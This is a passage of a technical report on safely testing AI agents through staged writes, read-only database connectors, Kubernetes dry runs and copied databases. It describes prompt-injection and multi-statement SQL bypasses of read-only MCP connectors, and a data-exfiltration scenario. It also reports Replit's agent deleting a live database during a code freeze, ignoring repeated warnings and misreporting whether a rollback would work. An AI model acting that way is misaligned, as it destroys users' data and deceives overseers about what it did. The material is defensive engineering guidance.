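Within a single run, the live and staged agents see almost the same things. The live agent's issue is not created until the agent has finished, so a live agent that lists the open issues at step 4 does not find it either. The rules for staged mode cover the write job's calls and previews, not the gateway's replies. The placeholder test failed because the agent could not see its own writes, but here that is normal in production, and a staged run reproduces it accurately.

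The agent's inability to see the result of its writes can still cause problems. Li found that frontier models usually check their writes against the records when they can and the outcome is in doubt. An agent that looks for its new issue and does not find it may request the issue again. By default, a run can create only one new issue, so under the specification the write job would then reject both requests. An optional setting drops new issues with the same title and tells the agent immediately. A staged run should reveal repeated requests as well as a live run would, because the agent has the same reasons to try again.

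Steering is the one feature that works differently within a staged run. When a maintainer turns it on, a normal run opens an issue before the agent starts so that people can comment with instructions while the agent works. Staged mode doesn't open this issue, because that would be a write, so maintainers can't use it to test steering.

The argument does not hold across runs. Suppose a workflow checks the project's documentation every morning and opens an issue for each outdated page. On Tuesday, a live agent can read Monday's issue and move on to the next page. A staged agent finds no issue, because none was created, and may propose the same one again. GitHub's own duplicate checks fail for the same reason. A staged agent that keeps notes in a GitHub comment also loses them, since the system saves the notes through the write job.

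Reactions to the agent's writes are missing too. Nobody answers a comment that the write job only printed, and no automatic tests run on a pull request that does not exist. A single staged run is therefore good evidence about an agent that sorts one issue and stops, but much weaker evidence about an agent that returns to its own work. A week of staged runs does not show what a week of live runs would look like.

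### What the delay costs

Since the write job starts only after the agent has finished, no step in the run can use the result of a write. SSW, an Australian software consultancy, advises developers to move steps that need such a result to a separate workflow. In its example of what to avoid, a workflow tells an agent to open issues about outdated documentation and then open pull requests that link to those issues by number, but the numbers do not exist yet. In the recommended version, the first workflow opens the issues with a shared label and triggers a second workflow, whose agent does the remaining work.

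SSW does not mention temporary identifiers, which should handle the links themselves. These identifiers cannot help when the agent has to decide what to do next based on the result of a write. For example, an agent may need to read the results of the automatic tests on its pull request and fix what failed. In the refund example, the customer would need a different email if the payment service refused the refund. Both cases require a second run.

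Splitting the work makes testing harder. If the maintainer stages the first of SSW's two workflows, it creates no issues, so the second agent finds none with the label. To test the second agent, somebody has to create suitable issues by hand or let the first workflow create real ones somewhere safe.

The repository can also change between the agent's decision and the write. If someone adds code to a pull request after an agent has reviewed it, the write job attaches the review to the version the agent read. For a check run, which is the pass or fail mark on a pull request, the job can be set to use the newest version, so the mark may apply to code the agent never saw. A refund job would face a similar problem if the clerk refunded the order first, so it should read the order again before it pays.

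A person can also carry out the requests in a recorded file later, but the specification limits this to people with the two highest standard roles in the repository. This resembles the replay feature that Katta plans for agent-shadow-mode and has the same risk of duplicates. Adding a label twice does no harm, but creating an issue or posting a comment twice leaves a second copy.

### Staged mode and shadow evaluation

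GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends giving a workflow more freedom in four steps. The workflow starts in report-only mode, moves to staged mode, goes through shadow evaluation if the maintainer needs to test real writes, and then writes to the live repository.

The term "shadow evaluation" is confusing because a staged run on real events is already a shadow run. In GitHub's shadow evaluation, the write job makes real changes, but to a disposable repository. GitHub describes staged mode as a way to see what the workflow would do, and shadow evaluation as a way to check that the real write path works.

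GitHub considers staged mode sufficient when the main risk is a bad decision. A maintainer can tell from a preview whether the agent chose the right label or wrote a sensible comment. It considers staged mode too weak in several situations:

- The workflow has to update real objects to prove that it works.
- Several runs at once might interfere with each other or create duplicates.
- Maintainers need to inspect the resulting state and not only the proposal.
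- The workflow writes to other repositories, needs special permissions or starts other workflows.

Under the specification, limits apply to each run separately and runs do not coordinate, so two runs that start together can each open an issue about the same bug. Each preview would show a reasonable proposal, and a maintainer who looked at only one would miss the duplicate.

Missing permissions can cause a similar failure. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, an organisation can forbid GitHub Actions from creating pull requests. By default, the write job then opens an issue with a link to the agent's branch. A staged run might therefore show a pull request that the live run could not create. A Jira preview that never contacts Jira also cannot reveal an expired password.

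Shadow evaluation also needs a reliable record for comparison. GitHub advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it, rather than reconstruct it from logs later, and to record who made each later correction and whether to trust it. Suppose the agent would have labelled an issue "bug" and the live issue ends up labelled "question". The mismatch counts against the agent if an experienced maintainer chose the label, but is weak evidence if another automated workflow applied it. In GitHub's example, a production repository holds the real events and people's later decisions, and remains the reference for what was right. An operations repository holds the predictions, corrections and reports, and a shadow repository receives the test writes.

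GitHub gives no figures for how many faults each step catches. The order still makes sense because each step takes more effort than the one before, and if the preview shows bad decisions, there is no need yet for the later steps.

### What the maintainer has to set up

| Step | Setup | Where the agent's requests go |
|---|---|---|
| Report-only | Choose where the report appears, and switch off the automatic new issue if it should not be an issue | The run's log, or a single issue |
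| Staged mode | One line in the workflow file, plus a check in every custom job | A preview in the run's summary |
| Shadow evaluation | A disposable repository, permission to write to it and a place to save predictions | Real issues and pull requests in the disposable repository |
| Live | Remove the staged setting or point the workflow at the real repository | The real repository |

The first row can mislead a maintainer. If the section that lists the permitted outputs is missing, the compiler adds one that lets the agent open one issue per run. This may suit someone who wants a report, but a maintainer who left the section out to prevent writes may find a new issue in the live repository. Setting `create-issue: false` prevents this.

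GitHub's *TrialOps* describes a command that creates a disposable private repository, installs the workflow there, runs it and saves the results in a file. The maintainer has to provide the API keys and make sure the workflow can start on demand. To test a workflow that normally reacts to an issue, the maintainer gives the command the address of a real issue. The command can repeat a run several times to show how much the agent's output varies. Its "dry-run" option only previews the command, without running the agent.

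By default, the workflow runs against the maintainer's own repository but sends its outputs to the trial repository. These writes are real, but a second run that looks for earlier issues in the original repository won't find those from the first. To test repeated runs, a maintainer can use a mode that runs the workflow inside a chosen test repository and creates real issues there. Somebody then has to supply that repository with enough realistic issues for the agent to work on.

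Another option clones the contents of an existing repository into the trial so that the agent can analyse the actual code. The copy is private, but it includes any passwords or customer records left in the files. It remains after the test unless the maintainer deletes it or uses the automatic deletion option. The saved results stay on the maintainer's computer.

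## Postgres connectors for agents: read-only access that could still write

The agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows has a read-only token, and a separate job makes its changes. A company can copy only the read-only part of this design by giving its agent read-only access to the live database. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, calls this the first thing every team reaches for when it connects a language model to a production database. He founded Draxlr, which sells software for querying databases.

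An agent usually reaches a database through a connector, an MCP server with tools for listing tables and running queries. Many of the known failures involve PostgreSQL (Postgres), a widely used free database queried in SQL. In ordinary business software, programmers write the queries in advance and users fill in details such as an order number, but with a typical connector the agent writes the whole query. A read-only limit therefore has to block writes whatever text the model produces, even if a stranger has tricked it.

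### Four places to stop a write

Suppose a shop keeps its orders, refunds and tickets in one Postgres database, and the refund agent tries to add a refund. The shop can stop the write in four places:

| Place | How it works | What it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the query text | The connector rejects any query that looks like a write | Writes that the check recognises, before they reach the database | Writes that the check does not recognise |
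| Read-only transaction | The connector runs the query inside a transaction, a unit of work that the database completes or undoes as a whole, and declares it read-only | Changes to stored data while the transaction lasts | Anything that runs after the transaction ends |
| The account's own rights | An administrator lets the connector's database account read certain tables and do nothing else | Direct writes to the tables, whatever the query says | Functions in the database that run with somebody else's rights |
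| Read-only replica | The connector uses a second server, which copies every change from the live one and accepts none from its users | Changes to the data, even by a powerful account | Effects outside the data, such as programs that the account may start on the server |

If the database account can write, a single gap in either the text check or the read-only transaction is enough to change live data. The size of the gap in the text check depends partly on how developers build it. A list of forbidden commands lets through any write command they forgot to include. A list of permitted queries fails more safely, because an omission blocks a harmless read and somebody will probably complain.

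### Anthropic's reference connector

Anthropic, which created MCP, published a set of example servers, including one for Postgres that let an agent list tables, inspect their structure and run queries. The server was supposed to be read-only, so that a company could, for instance, let an agent answer questions about customer transactions without risking damage to the records. *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), by Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a company that sells monitoring and security software, explains why this guarantee failed.

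The guard was a read-only transaction. For each tool call, the connector did the following:

1. It took an open database connection from a pool that it kept for reuse.
2. It opened a read-only transaction.
3. It sent the agent's query to the database.
4. It returned the rows to the agent.
5. It rolled back the transaction and put the connection back in the pool.

This worked if the query contained a single write. Postgres rejected the write with an error that it could not run the command in a read-only transaction.

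However, the connector's Postgres library accepted several statements at once, and one of them could end the transaction. Postgres then ran the remaining statements outside it, limited only by the account's permissions. When the connector tried to roll back, there was no transaction left to undo, and Postgres only issued a warning. Datadog demonstrated this by deleting all the tables in a database.

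An attacker didn't need a database password. In Datadog's example, someone asks a chatbot connected to the database to run a query they have prepared. A shadow run can be open to the same attack because the agent works on real complaints, which anyone can write.

The flaw was in the connector from its release, and the fix took six months from the first report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic releases the connector |
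| 27 November 2024 | A security researcher reports the flaw through HackerOne, a service for reporting vulnerabilities |
| 1 April 2025 | A Datadog engineer, unaware of that report, submits another one with a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | Datadog sends the patch to Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the connector and releases a fix the same day |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixes the code in its repository and archives the connector, along with others it considers not ready for production |
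| 10 July 2025 | The connector's official status becomes "deprecated" |
| 21 August 2025 | Datadog publishes its account |

Anthropic's fix never reached people who installed the connector in the usual way, because the version on the download sites remained unpatched. When Datadog published its account, the connector still had about 21,000 weekly downloads from npm, a large library of JavaScript packages, and 1,000 as a ready-made container. Automated systems account for many such downloads, so the figures do not show how many databases were at risk. They do show that a retired connector can stay in use, so a company planning a shadow run should check which connector its agent framework installs.

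Datadog's patch sent each query in a form that allows only one statement, and it closed the connection after every call instead of reusing it. Closing the connection fixes a problem that even a restricted account does not prevent. An ordinary account can change some connection settings, such as the maximum time a query may take, and in the original connector a changed setting stayed in place for the next caller. Datadog showed that somebody could set the time limit so low that other people's queries failed until the connector discarded the connection, by default after ten seconds without use. The shadow agent therefore needs its own connector, because a test that shared one with the staff's assistant could interrupt their work.

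Other developers made the same mistake. Node.js Security traces a read-only bypass in another connector to the assumption that the library runs only one query at a time.

### AWS Labs and the limits of checking queries

The Postgres connector from AWS Labs, Amazon's collection of open-source tools, checked the text of each query against a blocklist. On 4 September 2026, AWS announced in *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) that this list was incomplete. An outsider with no login could put SQL in content that the agent later handled, and so change data despite the read-only limit.

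AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published five days later, describes a more serious flaw. In the connector's default read-only mode, an outsider could get the agent to run operating-system commands on the machine that hosted the database. This affected only companies that ran their own Postgres server and had given the connector's account either full administrator rights or the right to run programs on the server. Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws.

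The conditions in the second bulletin support AWS's main advice to give the connector its own account with only the rights it needs. The faulty check was the same for everyone, but outsiders could not use the flaw to run commands where the account lacked the required rights. AWS still recommends keeping the text check as a second layer. The check can catch mistakes early and costs the company nothing extra.

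In versions of AWS's MySQL connector up to 1.0.21, some statements could get past the read-only check. Version 1.0.23 closes that gap, but AWS calls the read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the effective boundary is what the database account may do (*CVE-2026-85788*, 2026).

Tests of a wider range of connectors found similar faults. As Vivek reports, the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand published a series of tests in July 2026 and found ways around the read-only limit in 14 SQL connectors, including the official one for the MariaDB database. The faults fell into three groups:

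- **Incomplete lists of forbidden commands.** Some connectors blocked the obvious writes but missed other commands that change something, such as a user's password.
- **Weak validation.** Some accepted several statements in one query, or missed a write inside a query that looked like a read.
- **Unsafe handling of inputs.** Some pasted the agent's inputs straight into a prepared query, so that the inputs could change what the query did.

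Vivek does not say how many connectors Hildebrand tested, so the 14 failures don't give a failure rate. His company also sells a hosted alternative. But other people have reported the same kinds of faults. A connector from ExecuteAutomation checked only how a query began, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw*, an entry in a vulnerability database. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* (2025) rates that flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity. ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, included a tool for read-only queries. Sawicki explains in *CVE-2026-48774* that the tool compared the query with a weak list of forbidden commands and then sent it over a connection that accepted several statements.

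A read-only limit also doesn't control who can use the connector. The flaws that the network company Akamai studied in database connectors included missing authentication and exposed data. If a company sets up a connector for a two-week shadow run and leaves it reachable from the internet, strangers may be able to read the customer records.

### Setting up an account that can only read

For read-only use, AWS tells administrators to create a separate account that can connect to the database, find the relevant groups of tables and read them, and to make read-only transactions the account's default. AWS warns against using the database's main administrator account, which can read stored credentials, end other people's sessions and ignore rules about which rows a user may see.

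Vivek argues that such an account is the only one of these layers that fails safely. If a bug in the connector's check lets a write through, the database still rejects it because the account has no right to write. This is mostly correct, but the protection comes from the missing write rights rather than the read-only default, which a Postgres session can switch off.

Functions are the main exception. A query can call a function stored in the database, and the function's creator can make it run with the creator's own rights. For example, a shop might have a function that returns a customer's details and records who looked them up. While the read-only default is on, Postgres refuses to add the row, so the lookup fails and returns nothing. If the session has switched the default off and the account is allowed to call the function, each lookup adds a row. According to CIRCL's entry, a query that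 begins like a read can also call functions that overload the server. The administrator therefore has to check which functions the account can use as well as which tables.

The account is quick to create and fairly easy to keep up to date. In Postgres, permission to read all existing tables does not cover tables added later, so if the shop moves its refunds into a new table, the agent gets an error until the administrator grants access. This may spoil part of the test, but it doesn't put any data at risk.

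The shop also needs to test the limit before the agent starts. It can send a write to an empty practice table through the agent's connector and account, then check the table from a different account. The connector's reply is not enough evidence, because a faulty connector might report an error after the change has gone through. Postgres can also list the account's rights, which covers tables that the test didn't touch. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations, which shows why a company has to test its isolation rather than assume it works. The shop should repeat the test whenever it updates the connector.

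### What the agent can do by reading

Even if no write gets through, the agent reads real data. Magebit's *magento2-mcp-db-tools*, a connector for online shops, is off by default, and its developers warn that it gives the agent's software "bulk read access to your production database". An agent handling a refund needs one customer's order, but a database account that can read the orders table can read everyone's. Whatever the agent reads goes to the language model, which another company may host, and into the trajectory that staff keep for review.

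Postgres can limit an agent's account to one customer's rows if the connector knows which customer the case concerns. Vivek recommends taking the customer's identity from the authenticated session and never from an input the model fills in, because the model could guess wrong or follow instructions hidden in a message. The setting should last for only one transaction, because a shared connection may otherwise carry it over to the next request, which could then return the wrong customer's rows. In a shadow run, the shop's software could take the customer number from the ticket before the agent starts. Unless the shop plans to keep the limit in live use, it may affect the test by hiding something the live agent would see, such as a second account in the same customer's name.

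Malicious instructions make broad read access more dangerous. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an AI system that has private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. He discusses a scenario from the security company General Analysis in which a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant connects to the database through an account that bypasses row-level security, and it reads messages written by customers. Read-only access stops an attacker from making the agent copy secrets into a table the attacker can see, but the agent could put them in an email or a request to an outside service, so the shop still has to intercept those calls.

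Some connectors replace personal details in query results with pseudonyms. An example configuration in afiqsazlan's *laravel-mcp-safe-sql* does this and connects the agent to a replica. Pseudonyms reduce the personal data that reaches the model and the logs, but they could interfere with a refund case. If a customer signs a complaint with her real name and the database shows a different one, a careful agent might decide that the order belongs to somebody else and refuse the refund, which it would not do in live operation.

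The logs are harder to limit. Vivek advises companies to record the exact text of every query and the number of rows it returned, which is enough to notice an attack. Even the query text can contain an email address that the agent searched for. Staff who review a shadow run also need to see the returned rows, since they can't otherwise tell whether a refund was right. Data-protection law applies to these records as it does to the originals.

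Reading also uses the live server's capacity. An agent that writes its own queries may search ten years of orders to find one customer, whereas a clerk opens one order at a time in an optimised program. DBHub, a connector for several kinds of database, has a read-only mode, row limits and query timeouts, according to the security company UpGuard. Row limits protect the server less than timeouts do, because the database may have to sort millions of rows before it returns ten. Row limits can also mislead the agent. If a customer has 150 payments and the connector returns only 100, the agent may miss a duplicate charge.

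A replica moves the load off the live server, but its data are slightly out of date. If the clerk issues the refund just before the agent reads the order, the agent may still see two charges and no refund. The delay is usually short, but it makes the shadow run differ from live operation if the live agent will read from the main server.

### A refund agent that meets a refusal

The refund agent reads the order at call 1 and finds two charges of 80 euros, as it would in a live run. At call 2 it tries to record the refund, and the database returns a permission error. From then on, the shop is testing how the agent responds to a denied write.

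Unlike a placeholder, the refusal gives the agent accurate information, so the missing refund at call 5 no longer contradicts what the agent was told. But the run still differs from a live one, where the refund would have gone through and the agent would have had a number to put in the ticket.

The agent could react in several ways:

- It may pass the case to a person and explain that it could not issue the refund. This is a good response to a missing permission, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have handled the rest of the case correctly.
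- It may reword the query and try again, perhaps several times. Staff who count these as duplicate refunds would be wrong, since the agent knew that the earlier attempts had failed.
- It may look for another tool that can make the payment. If the shop has forgotten to block one, the refusal makes it more likely that the agent will use it.
- It may tell the customer that the refund is on its way. This is a real fault, and one that the shop would want to know about before giving the agent any powers.

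The email at call 4 goes through a mail service, so the database account's permissions don't affect it. If the shop restricts only the database, the agent could send a real apology for a failed refund to a customer whom the clerk has already repaid. Each system the agent can write to needs its own limit. Some outside services issue only keys with full access, so the shop would have to intercept calls to them.

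These runs are most useful for judging what the agent does before its first write. The refused call still contains the order and the amount, so staff can check whether the agent chose the right customer and the correct amount, 80 euros. As with placeholders, the test loses little if the agent's only write comes at the end, but the refund agent's write is refused at call 2, which affects all the later steps.

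A read-only account is more useful combined with interception, so that only the agent's reads go to the real database. The agent then never sees a refusal during normal operation. If one appears in the log, a write has got past the interception, and the shop should stop the run and find out which tool sent it.

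## Kubernetes dry run: a server that answers as if it had acted

When an agent with a read-only database account tries to write, it learns only that the write failed. The agent can learn much more from a dry run, in which the real system responds to a write without storing it. Kubernetes, which runs other software on many machines, has one of the more thorough versions. Users send it descriptions of what should be running, such as three copies of a shop's checkout page. Kubernetes stores these descriptions, called objects, and starts and stops programs until the machines match them.

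An agent that looks after a shop's servers would do most of its work by creating and editing objects.

### What happens to a request

Every request goes to one program, the API server. The goal of Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the feature, was to let a user send a request that would normally change something and see whether it would succeed and what it would do, without the change happening. A write with the setting `dryRun=All` goes through the same stages as any other write:

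1. The server checks that the sender has permission to make the change.
2. If the request edits an existing object, the server merges the edit into the stored version and reports any conflict.
3. It fills in default values for settings the sender left out.
4. Add-ons that the company has installed may change the object, for example by setting the number of copies to three.
5. The server validates the result, and other add-ons can reject it under the company's own rules.
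6. The server skips the storage step and returns the finished object with the usual status code.

The agent therefore gets real refusals. If the company limits a team to fewer than fifty copies, a request for fifty fails in a dry run as it would in a live run, whereas a placeholder would have confirmed it.

Kubernetes' *package registry* code documentation describes a wrapper around the storage that either passes an operation through or only dry-runs it. The functions for creating, updating and deleting take a dry-run setting, but the functions for reading do not, so a read always returns what the store actually holds.

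`All` is the only value that turns on dry-run mode, and if a request contains `dryRun` with no value, the server makes the change. A company whose filter only looks for the word `dryRun` would let that request through. In *Create dry-run query parameter on CREATE/UPDATE/PATCH/DELETE handlers*, a message to the project's developers, Pelisse (2018) proposed adding the setting as early as possible, because older servers that did not support it would accept a dry-run request and make the change. Any service that ignores settings it does not support has this problem, so a company should test the mode on a disposable object before relying on it.

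At least one kind of request cannot use dry-run mode. An experimental option lets an administrator force the deletion of a corrupted object, which skips the usual safety checks and may break the whole installation. According to the current Kubernetes documentation, such a request must omit the dry-run setting.

### Checking on the user's own machine

Kubernetes' earlier dry run ran inside kubectl, the command-line tool, and never contacted the server. As Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains, it skipped the server's validation and the add-ons' rules. For example, only the server validates the names of custom resources, which are object types that a company adds to Kubernetes. The local version also could not show which defaults the server would fill in, what the add-ons would change, or in what order the server would merge two lists.

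The two versions are easy to confuse because they share a flag. `kubectl` now distinguishes `--dry-run=client` from `--dry-run=server`, but a bare `--dry-run` kept its local meaning for a time under the design document's transition plan. An agent using the command line could run the local check, read that the object was "created", and tell staff that the server had accepted it. Staged mode in GitHub Agentic Workflows has a similar weakness.

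`kubectl diff` also uses the server's dry run. It compares the stored object with the one the dry run returns and prints only the differences. This helps people review an agent's proposals. The output includes changes the agent did not ask for, such as those an add-on would make.

### Side effects inside the checks

Skipping the storage step was not enough to make dry run harmless, because some of the checks have side effects. When someone asks to run a program, the quota check deducts the resources it needs from the team's allowance before later checks have approved the request. Normally, another process corrects the figure if a later check rejects the request. Without a change to the quota check, a burst of dry runs could use up the allowance for programs that never start.

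KEP-576 therefore called for reviewing every built-in check and changing those with side effects. Besides the quota check, it names one that limits event messages and one that creates a missing namespace (a named group of objects).

Add-ons were harder because outsiders write them. Many are webhooks, separate programs that the server contacts over the network, and a webhook can do anything when it receives a request, including changing records in another system. The design document proposed a yes-or-no field in which an add-on's author would declare support for dry runs. The field in use today, `sideEffects`, is more specific. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, its values are:

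- `None`, if contacting the add-on never has side effects.
- `NoneOnDryRun`, if it may have side effects but the add-on suppresses them when a request carries the dry-run mark.

If a request would involve an add-on without either declaration, the server fails the request without contacting the add-on. This default is safe because the shadow run loses one call instead of causing an unexpected change. The Kubernetes server applies this rule to every client, whereas MCP's tool labels depend on each client to do so.

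However, the server can't verify the declaration, just as an MCP client can't verify a read-only label. If an add-on marked `None` writes to a billing system, it will do so in a dry run too. A company should therefore check what its add-ons do before it lets an agent send hundreds of dry runs.

Add-ons receive the object, which may contain passwords, and some run outside the company's Kubernetes installation. If an add-on doesn't reply in time (ten seconds by default), its settings determine whether the server rejects the request or continues without the add-on. A dry run while an add-on is down could therefore accept a request that the add-on would reject once it is working again.

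### A create followed by an update

Suppose an agent sets up a web page where the shop's customers can register returns. It creates an object that runs one copy of the page and then raises the number of copies to three. In the shadow run, a program between the agent and the server adds `dryRun=All` to every write.

| Agent's step | Reply in live operation | Reply in the dry run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look for "returns-page" | Not found | Not found |
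| 2. Create it with one copy | The new object | An object that looks much the same |
| 3. Change it to three copies | The updated object | Error: not found |
| 4. Check that the copies are running | Three running copies | Not found |

Step 3 fails because the server kept nothing from step 2. The design document specifies this error because a real update of a missing object would also fail. Each reply is correct for its own request, but a live server would not give both in sequence. The agent may conclude that step 2 failed and create the object again. A live server would reject the second create with an "already exists" error, but the dry run accepts it every time. The agent could therefore repeat steps 2 and 3 until it reaches its step limit.

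People run into the same problem without an agent. If a set of files creates a namespace and then puts objects in it, the server accepts the namespace in a dry run but rejects the objects, because the namespace was never created. The error seems to point to a fault in the files, but they may work in a live run.

The result also depends on the type of write. In a server-side apply, the sender describes the desired object and the server creates it if it is missing, so an agent that applied a full description with three copies at step 3 would get a success response.

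If the object already exists, the update succeeds, but the reply leaves out the agent's earlier changes. Suppose the returns page is already running with one copy. The agent sends a patch (a request containing only the change) to raise the number to three, then another to install a new version of the page. The second reply shows the new version with one copy, because the server merged the patch into the stored object, which still has one copy. An agent that replaces the whole object each time can avoid this by building each request on the previous reply. The server should not reject such a request as outdated, since under the design a dry-run update leaves the object's version number unchanged.

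### Invented identifiers and missing consequences

KEP-576 proposed leaving generated names and unique identifiers empty in a dry run, because the real request would produce different ones. The current Kubernetes documentation instead warns callers not to rely on these values because they will probably differ from the real ones. The warning also covers times, network addresses and ports that the server assigns, and anything an add-on fills in.

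An empty field would be safer for an agent, because the agent would notice that it had no name to use. If it receives a realistic name, it can include that name in a later request or a note to staff, even though the name refers to nothing. A realistic value can still be useful for judging a shadow run, as an invented refund number would be at call 3 of the refund example.

A dry run skips everything Kubernetes would do after storing the object. Knative is software for running web services on Kubernetes, and its *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* lists the skipped steps: starting programs, checking whether the service is ready, and contacting outside systems, for instance to look up the exact version of a packaged program. If the agent misspells the package name, the dry run can succeed even though the page would never start. An agent that waits for its page to start will wait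 until it gives up.

The dry-run reply to a single request can also be wrong. Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes, recorded a bug in which the dry run still showed fields that the real request would remove. The bug appeared when users moved an object from kubectl's older way of applying changes to server-side apply.

### How much other dry runs answer

Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual machines, accepts a `DryRun` setting that checks whether the caller has permission to make a request. It returns an error either way, `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. The reply doesn't describe the machine or show whether one is available. An agent could also mistake `DryRunOperation` for a failure, so the program that passes on the reply should explain in plain words that the caller has permission.

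Terraform, HashiCorp's program for setting up cloud services from configuration files, has a `plan` command that reads what exists, compares it with the files and lists what it would create, change or destroy. If the cloud provider hasn't assigned a value yet, such as the address of a new machine, the plan shows "(known after apply)". An agent can't mistake this for a real address, as it could with an invented value from Kubernetes.

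A Terraform plan also covers many objects together, so a firewall rule can refer to a machine that the same plan would create. Separate Kubernetes dry runs fail in this case because the first one doesn't create the object that the second one refers to. But the cloud provider can still refuse Terraform's actual request, for example because the company has reached an account limit. A Kubernetes dry run would catch a breach of Kubernetes's own quotas, because it goes through the server that enforces them.

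Stripe, a payment company, instead offers sandboxes, which are test environments with their own access keys and records. No real money moves in them. If an agent issues a refund in a sandbox, it gets a refund number and sees the refund when it looks up the payment later. A sandbox is not strictly a dry run, because Stripe stores the result, but it lets the agent see its own writes, which Kubernetes' dry run does not.

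| Interface | What the caller gets back | What a later read shows |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 `DryRun` | Whether it has permission | No change |
| Terraform `plan` | A list of proposed changes, with unknown values marked | No change |
| Kubernetes dry run | The object as the server would have stored it, with some different generated values | No change |
| Stripe sandbox | A complete result | The change, inside the sandbox |

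In the refund example, a dry run works on the real order, but the sandbox does not contain the customer who paid 80 euros twice. Before the agent starts, somebody has to create a test customer with two test payments, and the shop's software has to translate between the real order and its test version.

The sandbox also covers only the payment. Stripe would normally notify the shop's order database of the refund, so unless the shop connects a test copy of that database to the sandbox, the refund is missing again at call 5.

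### Why business software rarely offers a dry run

Dry runs are uncommon in the software for orders, tickets and email that customer-service agents use, and the history of the Kubernetes feature suggests why. Kubernetes was well suited to dry runs because every change goes through one server to one store, and other programs act only after the store has changed. Skipping the write to the store therefore prevents most of the effects. Even so, the developers had to revise built-in checks, create a declaration for add-ons and test every known type of object. The feature then spent at least four releases in beta.

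In a typical ticket system, saving a reply may email the customer, stop a timer and notify another company's software, and the company using the system may have added its own automatic rules. A vendor that wanted to offer a dry run would have to find and suppress each of these effects, and repeat the work for every new feature. If it missed one, the dry run would be worse than none, because users would send requests believing they had no effect. A dry run also can't return results that depend on the real action. For example, a mail service can check the format of an address, but it can't determine whether a message will arrive without sending it.

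For many vendors, a separate test environment is probably less work, since it can run the normal software without connections to the outside world. The customer then has to fill the environment with realistic records.

### Using a dry run with an agent

A dry run requires the same permission as the real request, so the agent's account needs write access. This gives up the main advantage of a read-only account, because a single write request without the dry-run setting changes the cluster. The company should therefore not rely on instructing the agent to add the setting.

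A safer arrangement enforces the setting twice. A program between the agent and the server can hold the credentials and add `dryRun=All` to every write, replacing whatever value the agent supplied. The company can also install an add-on that rejects any write from the agent's account unless it is a dry run. The server's message to an add-on contains both the sender's name and the dry-run mark, so the rule itself is short. It needs some care to set up:

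- The rule has to cover every type of operation and object, including connections into a running program, where a command would take effect immediately.
- The server should reject the request if it can't reach the add-on. This is the default.
- The agent's account must not have permission to change the add-on settings, because the server does not send those changes to add-ons for checking.
- A new rule takes a few seconds to come into force, so the company should test it with a harmless write before the agent starts.

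The server answers a dry run with the normal status code, so an agent behind such a program has little reason to suspect a test when it makes its first write. On the command line, however, kubectl adds "(server dry run)" to its confirmation, which may reveal the test to the agent. The "shadow" field in agent-shadow-mode's default placeholder may do the same.

The replies show staff whether the real server would have accepted each request, which a log of intercepted calls can't. Staff can then separate requests that the server would have refused from those that it would have accepted but that were bad decisions. A refusal also tests the agent, because a good agent will read the error, correct the request and try again. The company doesn't have to maintain an imitation of the server's rules, since the dry run uses the installation's current rules and settings.

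The mode remains useful after the shadow run. A live agent can send each change as a dry run first, show a person the differences and make the real change only after approval. The real request should include the version number of the object the person reviewed, so that the server rejects the update with a conflict error if somebody else has edited the object since. The agent then has to prepare a new proposal.

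## Copied databases and discardable layers: Replit, NaSh and Cordon

A Kubernetes dry run stops working at the agent's second step because the server has kept nothing from the first. One alternative is to let the agent make real changes to something the company can discard afterwards: a copy of a database, a temporary layer over a set of files, or a transaction that is never committed. The agent's later reads then include its own changes.

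Replit, NaSh and Cordon all use some form of this idea, though they were built for purposes other than shadow runs. Replit is an online service where people build software by describing it to an agent. NaSh is a design for a command line that accepts ordinary language. Cordon is a research prototype that holds back an agent's actions until software has checked them as a group.

### One database for testing and for customers

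In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies, was trying out Replit's agent. The project was under a freeze on all changes to live systems. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts that, despite the freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

After the deletion, the agent said a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand. The agent also attributed the deletion to panic over empty query results. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, since the same model had been wrong about the rollback.

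SaaStr's own account points to a simpler problem. The agent used the live app's database during development, which nobody at SaaStr had expected, so a mistaken command could directly affect real data. The agent had also made unauthorised code changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters, so a company can't rely on instructions to keep a shadow run harmless.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the deletion "should never be possible", according to NDTV, and that the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the first version of this separation as a beta feature that gave developers a development database by default.

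According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, every published app that stores data now normally has separate development and production databases. The agent can change the development database but can read the production one only through a read replica. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies changes in the database's structure, such as a new column, to production after the user approves them. Older apps moved to this arrangement later, and the page still explains how to recognise one that uses the same database for development and production.

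This protects customers, but it is not yet a shadow run. A development database usually holds test records, so a refund agent working there would not find the customer who paid twice. Replit's publish preview comes closer because it is a temporary, isolated copy of the production environment where the user can try the new version on real data before customers see it.

Replit also uses copies to undo an agent's work. Until December 2025 it kept its development databases with Neon, a hosted Postgres service. Neon describes a design in which each checkpoint in an app's history corresponds to a branch, a separate version of the database that starts from a chosen moment and can then change independently. The history typically went back seven days. According to Plushcap's *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, a summary of a post by Replit's Connor Brewster and Luis Héctor Chávez, the company's later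 design combines instant copies of the file system, versioned databases and isolated sandboxes.

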